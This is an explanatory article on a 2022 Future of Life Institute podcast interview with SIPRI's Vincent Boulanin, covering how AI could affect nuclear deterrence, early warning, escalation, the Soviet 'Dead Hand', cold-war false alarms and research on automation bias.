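# Vincent Boulanin on military use of AI: the 2022 Future of Life Institute Podcast interview

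## The interview, its guest and the background

The Future of Life Institute's *Vincent Boulanin on Military Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is a podcast episode about how armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI), above all in nuclear weapon systems. Gus Docker, the host, interviews Vincent Boulanin, a political scientist at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The episode came out on 8 December and runs for about 48 minutes. It is the second of two conversations with Boulanin, after the Institute's *Vincent Boulanin on the Dangers of AI in Nuclear Weapons Systems* (2022), which came out on 1 December.

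### The guest and the host

Boulanin earned his doctorate in Paris and joined SIPRI in 2014. SIPRI, an independent institute founded in 1966, uses open sources to study armaments and arms control. Its staff profile, *Dr Vincent Boulanin*, lists his current post as director of the Governance of Artificial Intelligence Programme.

His main work on the subject of the two episodes is a long SIPRI study, *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020). It examined what each of the eight declared nuclear-armed states was doing with AI and what that might mean for its nuclear forces. (It left out Israel, which neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons.) The study came at the end of a two-year project and drew on workshops in Sweden, China, Sri Lanka and New York, where AI specialists met people who work on nuclear strategy and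 arms control. Official sources contained little about what governments wanted from AI in their nuclear forces, and Boulanin and colleagues presented their view of the net effect as informed speculation. They thought AI could steady or unsettle relations between nuclear powers, depending on the country and the region.

The other half of his career concerns autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. He has spoken several times before the United Nations group of government experts that discusses such weapons, and has briefed the UN Security Council on emerging technologies. He and Maaike Verbruggen wrote a 2017 SIPRI survey of how far autonomy in weapons had developed. In 2024 he became an expert member of an international commission on responsible military AI.

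Docker had introduced himself as the podcast's new host only on 6 October 2022, in the Future of Life Institute's *Philip Reiner on Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2022). His background is in philosophy and computer science, according to the Institute's *Gus Docker* page. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change through grants, public education and advocacy at the UN, in Washington and in the EU institutions. The *FLI October 2022 Newsletter* (2022) led with the Institute's open letter against nuclear escalation, and the newsletter that the Future of Life Institute (2023) sent out three months after the interview had the headline "Progress on Autonomous Weapons!" This does not count against what Boulanin said, but the organisation that broadcast the interview had a position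 on his subject.

### What the two conversations covered

The first episode, about 45 minutes long, opens with what strategic stability means and how AI might reduce nuclear risk, then moves to the detection of nuclear submarines and AI in nuclear command and control. The later chapters cover the game theory of nuclear war and how accidental or inadvertent escalation could lead to disaster. Accidental escalation happens when an action nobody planned takes a conflict across a threshold, and inadvertent escalation happens when one side acts deliberately and the other unexpectedly reads the act as crossing a threshold.

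The second episode has nine chapters. The lengths below come from the timestamps in FLI's notes, except the last, which depends on the running time and is approximate.

| Starts at | Chapter | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 00:00 | Introduction | 0:45 |
| 00:45 | Categorizing risks from AI and nuclear | 6:55 |
| 07:40 | AI being used by non-state actors | 5:17 |
| 12:57 | Combining AI with nuclear technology | 2:16 |
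| 15:13 | A human should remain in the loop | 9:52 |
| 25:05 | Automation bias | 4:53 |
| 29:58 | Information requirements for nuclear launch decisions | 5:24 |
| 35:22 | Vincent's general conclusion about military machine learning | 2:00 |
| 37:22 | Specific policy measures for decreasing nuclear risk | about 10:30 |

Docker and Boulanin spent the first 15 minutes classifying risks, discussing actors other than governments, and starting on the combination of AI with nuclear technology. They then spent about 20 minutes on the human decision-maker. Half of that time covered whether a person should stay in the loop, and the rest covered automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough) and what a leader needs to know before ordering a launch. After a two-minute general conclusion, they discussed policy measures for the rest of the interview.

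The interview's title is broader than its contents. Of the eight chapter titles after the introduction, four include the word "nuclear" and none mentions autonomous weapons, although Boulanin has written extensively about them. "A human should remain in the loop" is the only chapter title that is a claim rather than a topic, and it is the closest thing in the notes to a statement of his position.

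The notes give no further detail. FLI's page has a heading for a transcript, but in September 2026 the text under it still read "Coming soon". The Institute's newer podcast site has the same notes and no transcript. The chapter titles show what the two men talked about and for how long, but not how Boulanin argued. The evidence for his arguments is his published work, which was written at different times, often with co-authors, and may not match what he said to Docker.

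### How nuclear deterrence depends on warning and command

Nuclear weapons deter an attack only if some of them would still be usable after it. Suppose one country could destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in a single blow. In a bad enough crisis it might be tempted to try, and the rival, knowing this, might be tempted to fire first. If enough of the rival's weapons would survive, both temptations shrink. Strategists use the term "second strike" for nuclear retaliation by a state that has already been hit. During the cold war the United States and the Soviet Union spent heavily on making their second strikes credible, with bombers, land-based missiles and missiles on submarines. They protected these forces by hardening silos or keeping the weapons on the move. Philip Reiner, a former White House and Pentagon official who now runs the Institute for Security and Technology, went over this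 logic with Docker two months before Boulanin's interview and granted that it is counterintuitive. To deter a nuclear attack, a state has to prove that it can absorb one and hit back.

This is supposed to produce strategic stability, a condition in which nuclear-armed states have little incentive to strike first, even in a crisis. The term has many definitions. Boulanin and colleagues chose a narrow one, in which states have no incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build up more of them. They add that states in this condition are confident that no adversary could undermine their deterrent by nuclear or other means. Stability in this sense therefore depends on what governments believe about each other's forces as well as on the forces themselves.

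Nuclear command and control covers the people, procedures and systems through which a state manages its nuclear weapons and orders or prevents a launch. Without it, weapons that survived an attack could not be used. It must ensure that the weapons work when the legitimate authority wants them and do not go off at any other time, and these two aims are in tension. Americans usually add "communications" and call it NC3. Reiner told the Future of Life Institute that the US version contains more than 200 separate systems, and a head of US Strategic Command has said publicly that even he does not really understand how it all works. Other countries' arrangements differ. Britain's deterrent is based on submarines and needs a very different system from the American one, while Pakistan has a smaller arsenal and a different chain of authority.

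Much of this equipment is old, partly by choice. US forces were still coordinating nuclear operations with 8-inch floppy disks in 2016, and reportedly replaced them in 2019. New digital parts can give intruders new ways in, and the people responsible for nuclear weapons have generally preferred machines whose faults they know.

Early warning is the part of the system that detects an incoming missile attack, using satellites, radars and software. It leaves little time to respond. Reiner recalled a US national security adviser of some decades ago who said that he would have three minutes to work out what the warning meant and bring it to the president, who would then have four minutes. Reiner thinks the time has shrunk since.

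Such haste matters more because the United States and the Soviet Union both adopted postures of launch on warning, under which the leadership may fire when its sensors indicate an attack, before the attacking missiles have landed. Launching early prevents the missiles from being destroyed in their silos, but the decision then depends on the sensors being right, whereas a state that waits for the explosions before retaliating knows that it has been hit.

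Automation also entered nuclear forces this way, long before the present interest in AI. From the 1960s, both superpowers looked to computers to help target missiles, transmit launch orders and detect attacks. Faster processing of radar data was supposed to give leaders more time to think. The question in Boulanin's two episodes is therefore how newer software changes a system that has relied on automation for some sixty years.

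### Machine learning, autonomy and the place of the human

Most of the newer software is built with machine learning, which means fitting a program to data instead of writing every rule by hand. Suppose an air force wants a program that finds missile launchers in satellite photographs. In the older approach, engineers would try to write rules for what a launcher looks like from every angle and in all weather. With machine learning, they collect many photographs, label the ones that contain launchers, and let a procedure adjust the program until its answers match the labels. The program can then sort new photographs if they are similar enough to the old ones. Other kinds of machine learning don't use labels, or adjust the program according to how well it scores at a task. Boulanin and colleagues dislike the word "learning" because it invites a comparison with people, whereas the procedure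 finds statistical relationships in past data.

This makes the technique good at recognising patterns, which armed forces look for in radar returns, intercepted signals and troop movements. It also makes the results hard to inspect. Engineers can observe the inputs and outputs but often cannot explain the steps between, so they cannot be sure how the program will respond to something unlike its training data. Boulanin and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, who produced images that meant nothing to people but that image-recognition software labelled as familiar objects with more than 99 per cent confidence. Such a mistake matters little in a photo library, but staff at a warning centre would have only minutes to find it.

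The 2020 study covers only what it calls narrow AI, programs that do one kind of task and are reliable only in the conditions they were made for. That description fits the software of 2020 better than the general-purpose models that have come since, but the point about opacity is less dated.

Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a task without human input once somebody has activated it. It often goes together with machine learning, but either can exist without the other. After launch, a ballistic missile steers itself to its target using techniques far older than the present wave of machine learning, while a machine-learning program that sorts photographs for an analyst may not trigger any action. Machine learning has widened the range of tasks that a machine can perform alone, particularly in surroundings that nobody could describe in advance.

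Boulanin and colleagues distinguish three levels of autonomy by what is left for the human to do:

- A semi-autonomous system performs some operations by itself but stays under the active control of an operator.
- A human-supervised system runs entirely by itself while an operator watches and can step in.
- A fully autonomous system runs without an operator's direct oversight.

The same equipment can move between levels. Missile defences generally have a mode in which commanders authorise interception in advance, because an incoming missile may leave no time to ask for approval. A machine can also be at different levels for different functions. An aircraft might fly itself across a continent but need a person's consent to release a weapon, so calling a system "autonomous" is not very informative without specifying which functions are meant.

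A system with a human in the loop cannot complete a critical action until a person approves it, which places it at the semi-autonomous end. The interview's longest run of chapters is about this arrangement. For nuclear weapons, the critical action is normally the launch. Before a launch, sensors pick up a signal, software classifies it, and a person or machine judges it to be an attack. A state could automate all these earlier steps, leave a president four minutes to decide using what a screen shows, and still truthfully say that a human is in the loop.

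## How AI could raise or lower the risk of nuclear war

AI could enter at any of the steps that lead to a launch, and Boulanin and colleagues sorted the dangers into three layers. The first applies to any use of AI. Machine learning is unpredictable, and an attacker can feed a system false signals (spoofing) or corrupt the data it learns from (data poisoning). The second comes from military use, where AI speeds up fighting, makes an opponent's capabilities harder to judge and can erode human control over force. The third is specific to nuclear forces, where AI might threaten a state's ability to launch a second strike or escalate a crisis to nuclear use. The layers are connected, so making machine learning less opaque would also reduce nuclear risk.

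### Four places for AI in a nuclear force

Boulanin and colleagues saw major promise for AI in early warning and surveillance. A drone could analyse its own sensor data to spot unusual troop movements, and software could search intelligence from many sources for signs that an adversary was preparing an attack.

They expected little change in command and control in the near term. They wanted machine learning kept out of launch control because it is too opaque for a task in which a mistake could be catastrophic. They also pointed out that a government that wanted to automate its launch procedures wouldn't need machine learning, since ordinary rule-based software would do. AI could still play a supporting role, for example in drones that stay in the air for days and could relay orders if satellite links failed.

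Their main example of a delivery system was Poseidon, a nuclear-powered Russian underwater drone that can carry a nuclear weapon and reportedly has a range of 10,000 kilometres. It has to run autonomously because nobody can steer a vehicle remotely at such depths and distances.

The last area is non-nuclear operations. A conventional missile with better guidance might get past air defences and destroy a nuclear launcher. The victim would lose part of its second-strike capability even though the attacker had used no nuclear weapon.

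### How a crisis could escalate

Armed forces want AI partly because it saves time. But if both sides have it, the fighting speeds up, so commanders have less time to decide and need even more automation to keep up. Boulanin and colleagues thought this raised the risk of accidental escalation, for instance through a false alarm that leaves a leader only minutes to react.

Inadvertent escalation has more to do with ambiguity. A remotely controlled drone looks much like an autonomous one, and a radar operator may not know whether a drone carries a camera or a bomb. A participant in SIPRI's workshops devised a scenario set near Murmansk, a major Russian naval base. Underwater sensors there pick up an unknown object, which could be a submarine or an autonomous torpedo. Russia puts its naval and air forces on high alert. American surveillance detects the change, and the United States raises the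 alert level of its own forces, which Russia is bound to see as a threat. The object is actually a surveillance drone belonging to a non-nuclear American ally, which has lost control of it and hasn't told the United States.

Everyone in this scenario except the ally behaves reasonably, and a phone call might end the crisis. AI contributes the drone and some of the ambiguity, but the crisis also requires murky water, forces that are ready to fire and a government that keeps quiet. Boulanin and colleagues called it a remote possibility, and a real incident suggests that a confrontation over a drone need not escalate. In December 2016 China seized an American underwater drone and returned it about a week later, with no serious damage to relations. Capturing a crewed submarine would have been far more serious. One American participant concluded that drones make low-level clashes more likely but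 do not make escalation more likely. However, the Chinese navy had the drone itself, while the Russian commanders in the Murmansk example have only a signal.

The workshop participants found it hard to believe that a state would escalate deliberately because its software predicted an imminent enemy attack. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so programmers would have to train such a system on war games, and a government would surely want other evidence before acting on its prediction. The participants thought it more plausible that a state far behind in conventional weapons, partly because of AI, would turn to nuclear weapons to compensate.

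AI may affect the risk of nuclear war before anyone deploys it. Inspectors can count an opponent's missiles but can't see how good its software is. A government that believes, even wrongly, that its second strike is in danger might build more nuclear weapons, put them on higher alert or drop a promise not to use them first.

Boulanin and colleagues still concluded that AI alone was unlikely to trigger the use of nuclear weapons, and that political tension, poor communication and unclear signals would matter at least as much. This is a fairly modest claim, since few wars have a single cause. They accepted that a technology that can't start a war alone may still make one more likely. Their conclusion rests on expert discussion of imagined scenarios, and they tied it to the political conditions of 2020.

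### The case for more AI

The same study contains much of the argument for using AI. Better sensors and faster analysis could give leaders a clearer picture and more time to think. Software that predicts when parts will fail could prevent malfunctions, and stronger cyber defences could protect the command system. Unmanned submarines and other delivery systems that are hard to destroy would make a second strike more certain. Outside the nuclear forces, AI could search satellite images and seismic records for signs of a treaty violation.

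AI's effect on nuclear stability depends heavily on which state gets the technology. Stability should improve if a weaker state uses AI to protect its forces, but if the stronger state pulls further ahead, the weaker one may fear for its deterrent.

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, took the argument about time much further in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), published by the website War on the Rocks and by Air University, a US Air Force institution. They wrote that Soviet bombers in the 1950s would have taken hours to reach the United States. Land-based missiles cut this to about 30 minutes and submarine-launched ones to about 15. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at five times the speed of sound or more, might leave six minutes. Stealthy cruise missiles could also arrive unnoticed and knock out parts of the command system before the main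 attack.

They proposed that the president choose responses in advance. An AI system would then detect an attack, pick the approved response that fitted and direct the forces to carry it out.

Lowther and McGiffin offered an automated system as one of four options. The United States could instead build forces that would survive a surprise attack, for example by moving missiles on roads and railways. It could adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. Or it could station missiles close to its rivals, so that they faced the same time pressure and had a reason to negotiate. Lowther and McGiffin wrote that the choice among these was not their main concern, so the usual summary that they called for a fully automated system slightly overstates their position. Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*,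 admitted that they had given their earlier article a provocative title to draw readers in and that most of the response was critical.

### What the Soviet "Dead Hand" did

The title refers to Perimetr, a system that the Soviet Union deployed in 1985 and Western writers call the Dead Hand. Boulanin and colleagues, following the journalist David Hoffman, describe its logic as a test with three conditions:

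- Someone has switched the system on.
- A nuclear weapon has hit Soviet soil.
- The communications link to the General Staff's war room is dead.

If all three conditions hold, the system begins the process of retaliation. If the link still works, the system does nothing, on the assumption that the leaders are alive and can decide. If the link is dead, authority to launch passes to whoever is on duty in a deep bunker.

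On this account, a human stayed in the loop, though a much more junior one, and a writer in War on the Rocks also describes a handover to a lower-level official. Other accounts, including Lowther and McGiffin's, make the system sound more automatic. Russia may still have it. A former commander of Russia's missile forces has said that it works and has been improved, but Boulanin and colleagues could not establish whether any upgrade involved AI.

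Perimetr may have been meant to calm Soviet leaders, since a leader who was sure of retaliation had less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. The United States feared a malfunction and never built an equivalent, although it had rockets that could broadcast recorded launch orders.

Perimetr made launch on warning less necessary. It waited for nuclear explosions and the loss of the leadership, which are hard to mistake. The American system that Lowther and McGiffin proposed would instead have automated launch on warning, acting on its own, possibly wrong, assessment of an incoming attack.

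The argument about time is also weaker than it looks. Six minutes is a hard limit only for a state that must fire before the missiles land, and the United States has submarines at sea that would very probably survive. The best objection is that submarines are no use if nobody is left to give the order, but a government can prepare for that without using software to judge an attack. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens only after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country.

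The proposal drew harsh criticism. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists covered it under the headline *Strangelove redux* (2019), and a reply in War on the Rocks called an autonomous system "a recipe for disaster" that rested on an unrealistic view of the threat and too much faith in automation. Another worry is that a state could use an automated system for aggression, with the threat of automatic launch as cover. Lowther and McGiffin themselves conceded a technical problem, since the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero learned through repeated play and nuclear war offers no such practice. They quoted Boulanin on the benefits of AI, but the passage is about detecting attacks, resisting hackers, managing forces and strengthening non-nuclear defences, and does not support automating the launch decision.

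### The danger outside launch systems

Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer think that much of the danger would remain even if every nuclear power kept AI away from the launch decision. Their June 2025 SIPRI paper, *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, examines AI in conventional forces and in the software that advises commanders.

Conventional and nuclear forces often share equipment. American early-warning satellites watch for both kinds of attack, and Russia's Iskander launchers can fire missiles with either kind of warhead. To win a conventional battle, a state might use AI to mount a cyberattack on a satellite system, and its opponent might mistake this for an attack on its nuclear deterrent.

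Decision-support software poses a less obvious risk. It may summarise a situation, predict what will happen next or recommend a course of action, and even a summary can influence a commander by what it puts first. Chernavskikh and Palayer think such systems are good at predicting physical outcomes, such as where a missile will land, but much worse at judging an opponent's intentions or resolve. They also cite a 2024 study in which language models often chose escalatory options in simulated crises. Models have changed a great deal since, so the study is weak evidence of how a current one would behave, but the reasons for the choices were unclear, and that problem persists. The danger is greatest for Russia and the United States, which can launch within minutes. A state that stores its warheads apart from its missiles has more time to discover a mistake.

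Their other concern is "counterforce", meaning attacks on an opponent's military forces, including its nuclear forces. AI could help find mobile missiles and submarines and guide conventional weapons to them. A state that expects to lose its nuclear forces this way may feel pressure to use them first. Chernavskikh and Palayer expect large, varied arsenals to stay fairly secure in the near term, but they are less confident about smaller ones such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea.

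### Could AI find every weapon?

Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed this question in detail on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. They said an attacker could defeat a second strike by destroying all the victim's weapons at once, cutting the command system that controls them, or shooting down whatever the victim fired back.

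Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find because seawater blocks radar, sound bends and fades in complicated ways, and the boats are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with one another. AI might help locate them by combining faint clues from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite images of wakes. The defender can respond with jamming or with decoys that play recordings of a submarine. An attacker would also need to find all of them, since a single boat may carry as many as 200 warheads.

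Destroying every submarine in a fleet is hard even for an attacker with a high chance of destroying each one. If a state has ten submarines at sea and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all ten is about 60 per cent (0.95¹⁰). Even at 99 per cent each, there is roughly a one in ten chance that at least one survives. In practice the outcomes would not be independent, because a good detection method might expose the whole fleet, or a good countermeasure might hide it.

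From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. Boulanin and colleagues had reported that naval experts were extremely sceptical of a "transparent ocean", in which submarines could no longer hide, but they thought drones could watch such chokepoints. Such surveillance matters most to states with only a few submarines.

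AI is better suited to finding mobile missiles. The United States probably already collects more images and signals than its analysts can examine, and software trained on pictures of launchers could greatly shrink the area to search. Defenders have cheap countermeasures, such as netting over roads, dummy vehicles and faster trucks. Missile defence looks less promising for the attacker, because decoys cost much less than interceptors.

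Winter-Levy called cyberattacks on command systems the biggest uncertainty. Attackers might use AI to break in, but defenders could also use it to fix vulnerabilities, and an attacker can't test its software on the real network without risking discovery. A president would also be reluctant to risk the country by trusting a program to have located every weapon.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani therefore expect deterrence to survive, but they think states that fear for their forces will build more warheads. These states may also let junior officers launch if the leadership is cut off, which protects their ability to retaliate but makes an accident more likely. Some strategists would object that an attacker need not destroy the whole arsenal. American policy has long treated losing two cities as very different from losing 20, so AI that let an attacker destroy 90 per cent of an arsenal might matter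 a good deal.

Their argument also depends on the defender having time to respond. If AI improves faster than states can adapt, a "window" may open in which one side's forces are exposed. Rivals would notice a fleet of new underwater sensors, but they might not notice better software for analysing existing data, so the exposed side might never learn that it needed to respond. This seems to be the most serious gap in the argument, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani acknowledge it. They expect slow bureaucracies and fear of retaliation to hold an attacker back even then, but they don't claim to know for how long.

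### Deepfakes and non-state actors

Docker and Boulanin also discussed actors other than governments. According to the 2020 study, such groups were dangerous mainly because they could deceive the people and machines that a nuclear power relies on for information. Someone could forge a video of American soldiers dying in a chemical attack in Syria, which might lead the public to demand nuclear retaliation. Fake recordings could suggest that the United States had put its nuclear forces on high alert, and rivals might then raise the alert level of their own forces. A capable attacker might also spoof early-warning sensors or poison the data behind them.

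The workshop participants thought all this was possible but difficult. Making a convincing fake took skill and data, spreading it took a campaign, and a nuclear power's intelligence services should eventually expose it. The participants discussed Jaish-e-Mohammed, an armed group reportedly interested in keeping India and Pakistan hostile. They doubted that it could run such a campaign, and it had simpler ways of causing trouble. A suicide attack in Kashmir in February 2019 killed 40 people and led India and Pakistan to bomb each other's territory, reportedly without either country changing its nuclear alert level.

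The technical part of that judgement is now out of date. Making a realistic fake video takes little expertise because civilian AI products automate most of the process. The remaining obstacle is that a government would have to believe the fake over its own satellites and intercepts. Participants from India and Pakistan worried that some states would be less prepared than others. Even a fake that is believed for only an hour could do a lot of harm in a two-hour crisis.

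Boulanin and colleagues also listed the spread of military AI to non-state actors as a risk, because so much of the technology has civilian uses. Such a group still looks far more capable of deceiving a nuclear power than of finding and destroying its well-protected second-strike forces.

### What has happened since 2020

Conventional forces have adopted AI faster than Boulanin and colleagues expected. In 2020 they thought the latest advances would take many years, if not decades, to become real military capabilities. By June 2025 Ukraine had used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and early-warning radar. These were conventional attacks on parts of a nuclear force, close to what Boulanin and colleagues had feared in 2020, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. That fits the view that AI alone is unlikely to trigger nuclear war, though the evidence comes from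 only one war.

The prediction about perceptions has held up better. Russia's revised nuclear doctrine of 2024 names drones among the aerospace attacks that could lead Russia to use nuclear weapons. Chernavskikh and Palayer think China is probably building up its nuclear forces partly because it worries about American conventional weapons, which it expects to become more autonomous. In both cases AI is one concern among several.

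Much less is known about AI inside nuclear forces. All nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their arsenals and investing in military AI, and just over half have said explicitly that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Salem reported in *STRATCOM* that Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, told its annual symposium that the Pentagon was modernising nuclear command and control and integrating AI and autonomous systems. He listed these as parts of one large programme and did not say that AI would have a role in launch decisions. Boulanin and colleagues did not expect any state to put machine learning in charge of a launch, and no public evidence shows that one has, but governments disclose so little that outsiders might not know.

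## Whether a human in the loop prevents a mistaken launch

The case for keeping a person in the loop rests largely on three false alarms from the cold war, in which early-warning equipment indicated a nuclear attack and people worked out that there was none. Boulanin and colleagues concluded from these cases that humans should remain in the loop, and a chapter of the interview has almost exactly that title.

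### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, computers at three American nuclear command posts showed a massive Soviet strike under way. The land-based missile force received a preliminary warning, and every interceptor aircraft in the North American air defences went on alert. Senior officers from the three posts conferred, checked the raw data from satellites and radars around the country, and found no sign of an attack. A simulated Soviet attack from a training tape had somehow got into the live warning display.

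On 3 June 1980 the failure of a single computer chip caused American systems to again report a Soviet strike, but the reported number of missiles kept changing. Missile and bomber crews went on alert while officers conferred, and the raw data again showed that the alarm was false.

In the famous Soviet case, the Oko satellite system reported five missiles on their way from the United States at about half past midnight on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was supervising the system, and his team checked the report against other intelligence, but the check was inconclusive. He still told his superiors that it was a false alarm, later explaining that nobody starts a war with only five missiles. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, said in an earlier Future of Life Institute podcast episode, *AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2018), that the satellites had picked up flashes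 that the software classified as launches. Petrov knew that the system was brand new and might well have faults, and he later put his confidence at roughly 50/50.

The two American cases are weaker evidence for human judgement than they look, because the officers compared one source of data with another, which a well-designed program could also have done. Petrov had no second source that gave a clear answer, so he relied on what he knew about American strategy and Soviet engineering, which nobody had put into the computer. His case is a much better argument for having a person in the loop, but it depends on one man's even-odds guess, and another officer might have guessed differently. Also, since no false alarm has led to a nuclear war, the record contains only those that did no lasting harm, and we can't tell from it how often people would fail.

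### How supervision fails

Boulanin and colleagues also warned that human supervision is not a cure-all, and described three ways it goes wrong, one of which is automation bias. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, divide this bias into acting on a machine's wrong advice and failing to act because the machine gave no alert. They cite a review that found people made more of these errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A better warning system might therefore make fewer mistakes but leave its operators less likely to catch them.

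People can also trust a machine too little. Boulanin and colleagues give the example of Iran Air Flight 655, a commercial airliner that the American warship USS Vincennes shot down on 3 July 1988. Kahn and colleagues give the same explanation, writing that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this in favour of their own mistaken judgement. The case is awkward for anyone who takes Petrov as a model, because he also overrode his equipment under stress and happened to be right.

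The third failure is a loss of situational awareness. Someone who has been watching a machine do the work may not grasp what is happening quickly enough in an emergency. Boulanin and colleagues blame this for two incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, in which American Patriot missile batteries fired on friendly aircraft. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) give a more complicated account in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They count three deaths and describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. The established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made things worse. This sounds at least as much like automation bias as lost awareness, and the two are probably hard to separate in a real accident.

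The Vincennes crew needed to trust their system more, while the Patriot crews needed to trust theirs less. To help operators rely on a system as much as its reliability warrants, Boulanin and colleagues recommend training them in what it can't do and testing displays on users to measure how well they understand the situation. They add that automation often increases the need for training, which is a problem for a military that buys it to reduce staff. SIPRI lists an article on "responsible reliance" on military AI that Boulanin and D. A. Lewis published in February 2023, two months after the interview.

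### Experiments on trust

Horowitz and Kahn tested how readily people follow a machine's advice on a military task. They recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants practised telling their own side's aircraft from the enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail, then did it ten times with seven or ten seconds to look each time. After most answers they received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answers. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing.

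Participants changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 per cent for people with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about the technology. Some of the advice was right, so these figures measure reliance on the advice rather than error.

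Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 per cent of the time and civilians 9.0 per cent. When the researchers counted only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the estimates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

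Both groups were equally prone to the opposite error, which Kahn and colleagues call algorithm aversion. In about 45 per cent of rounds they did not switch when the AI's advice was correct. This figure probably exaggerates their distrust, because it seems to include rounds in which the cadet had already given the answer the AI recommended and had nothing to change. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in about four rounds out of nine, there should have been about 524 rounds with AI advice, and the comparison covers nearly all of them (516).

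The cadets' lower error rate is encouraging, but the experiment can't show that training was the cause. Cadets differ from civilians in many ways, and the surveys took place three years apart. Cadets were also more willing to follow an adviser described as well tested, which is sensible only if the description is true. Above all, a cadet identifying aircraft for a small course credit is in a very different position from a general with a missile warning. The general would have staff and other sources of information, but also far more fear and no experience of a real attack. The experiment also didn't test whether people miss a threat when the machine gives no warning.

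### Would a modern Petrov catch the error?

Participants in SIPRI's workshops debated a modern version of the 1983 incident, in which an early-warning system built with machine learning wrongly reports an attack and commanders have minutes to respond. Some thought operators would trust such a system more than Petrov trusted his, and see less need to check it, because it would detect missiles better than older software.

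A Russian expert replied that "Petrov incidents actually happen all the time" and that nuclear-armed states had learned to live with them. He said that states with weapons on alert do not authorise a launch based on one system alone but cross-check several. If they used machine learning, he said, they would probably use different algorithms trained on different data.

Other participants doubted that every state would have the money or the will to do this. They thought an insecure government might rush machine learning into its warning system, and they repeatedly mentioned North Korea. Michael Horowitz, speaking to the Future of Life Institute alongside Scharre in 2018, had said that states that fear a disarming first strike have more reason to automate than the United States does. But in 2020 North Korea, India and Pakistan reportedly had neither early-warning systems nor nuclear weapons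 deployed for immediate use, so Boulanin and colleagues thought a Petrov incident there unlikely outside a deep crisis or a war. This reasoning applies only until those states build early-warning systems.

The Russian expert's argument is good for the states he had in mind, but it depends on the systems failing independently. Rautenbach (2022), in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*, explains why machine learning may make that difficult to achieve. Like software meant to predict an attack, warning software would need some simulated training data, because even test data are scarce for newer missiles. Its output could then look accurate but be wrong. Two programs trained on simulations with the same mistaken assumptions could easily make the same mistake.

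### What a leader would need to know

Boulanin and colleagues drew up a fairly demanding list of requirements for the information behind a launch decision:

- Warning should come from more than one type of sensor.
- The algorithms that interpret the signals should differ, and engineers should train them on different data, so that each can check the others.
- Trained analysts should verify the result and be able to recognise when it could be wrong.
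- Warning systems should stay separate from launch systems, with people as the only link between them.

One workshop expert went further on the last point and wanted the staff who run the warning system to be separate from those who authorise a launch. As warning software grows more complex, its operators may struggle to tell a real attack from a malfunction or a deliberate deception. Someone outside the warning centre can at least ask what other evidence supports the alarm.

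An example with invented numbers shows why independence matters so much. Suppose that the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in 10 million. A warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 100,000. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an alarm is real is

(chance of attack × detection rate) ÷ (chance of attack × detection rate + chance of no attack × false-alarm rate).

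The probability that an alarm signals a real attack is about 1 per cent. Over 10 million days there would be one attack on average and about 100 false alarms, so even an excellent system's alarms would nearly always be false.

If a second system were just as good and completely independent, both would give a false alarm on the same day only once in 10 billion days, and if both sounded, the chance of a real attack would be about 99.9 per cent. But if a tenth of false alarms had a cause that affected both systems, such as a shared data feed, both would be wrong together on 1 day in a million, and the chance that a double alarm was real would drop to about 9 per cent. A leader who saw both alarms could not tell from them which of these probabilities applied.

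The 1979 incident looks like a case of this kind. Three command posts showed the same attack, but their agreement meant little because the same simulation produced all three displays. The raw satellite and radar data were useful because the simulation had not affected them.

The invented false-alarm rate, one in about 270 years, is also low, since the United States had two serious false alarms within seven months. If there were one false alarm a year, the chance that a single alarm is real would be about 1 in 28,000.

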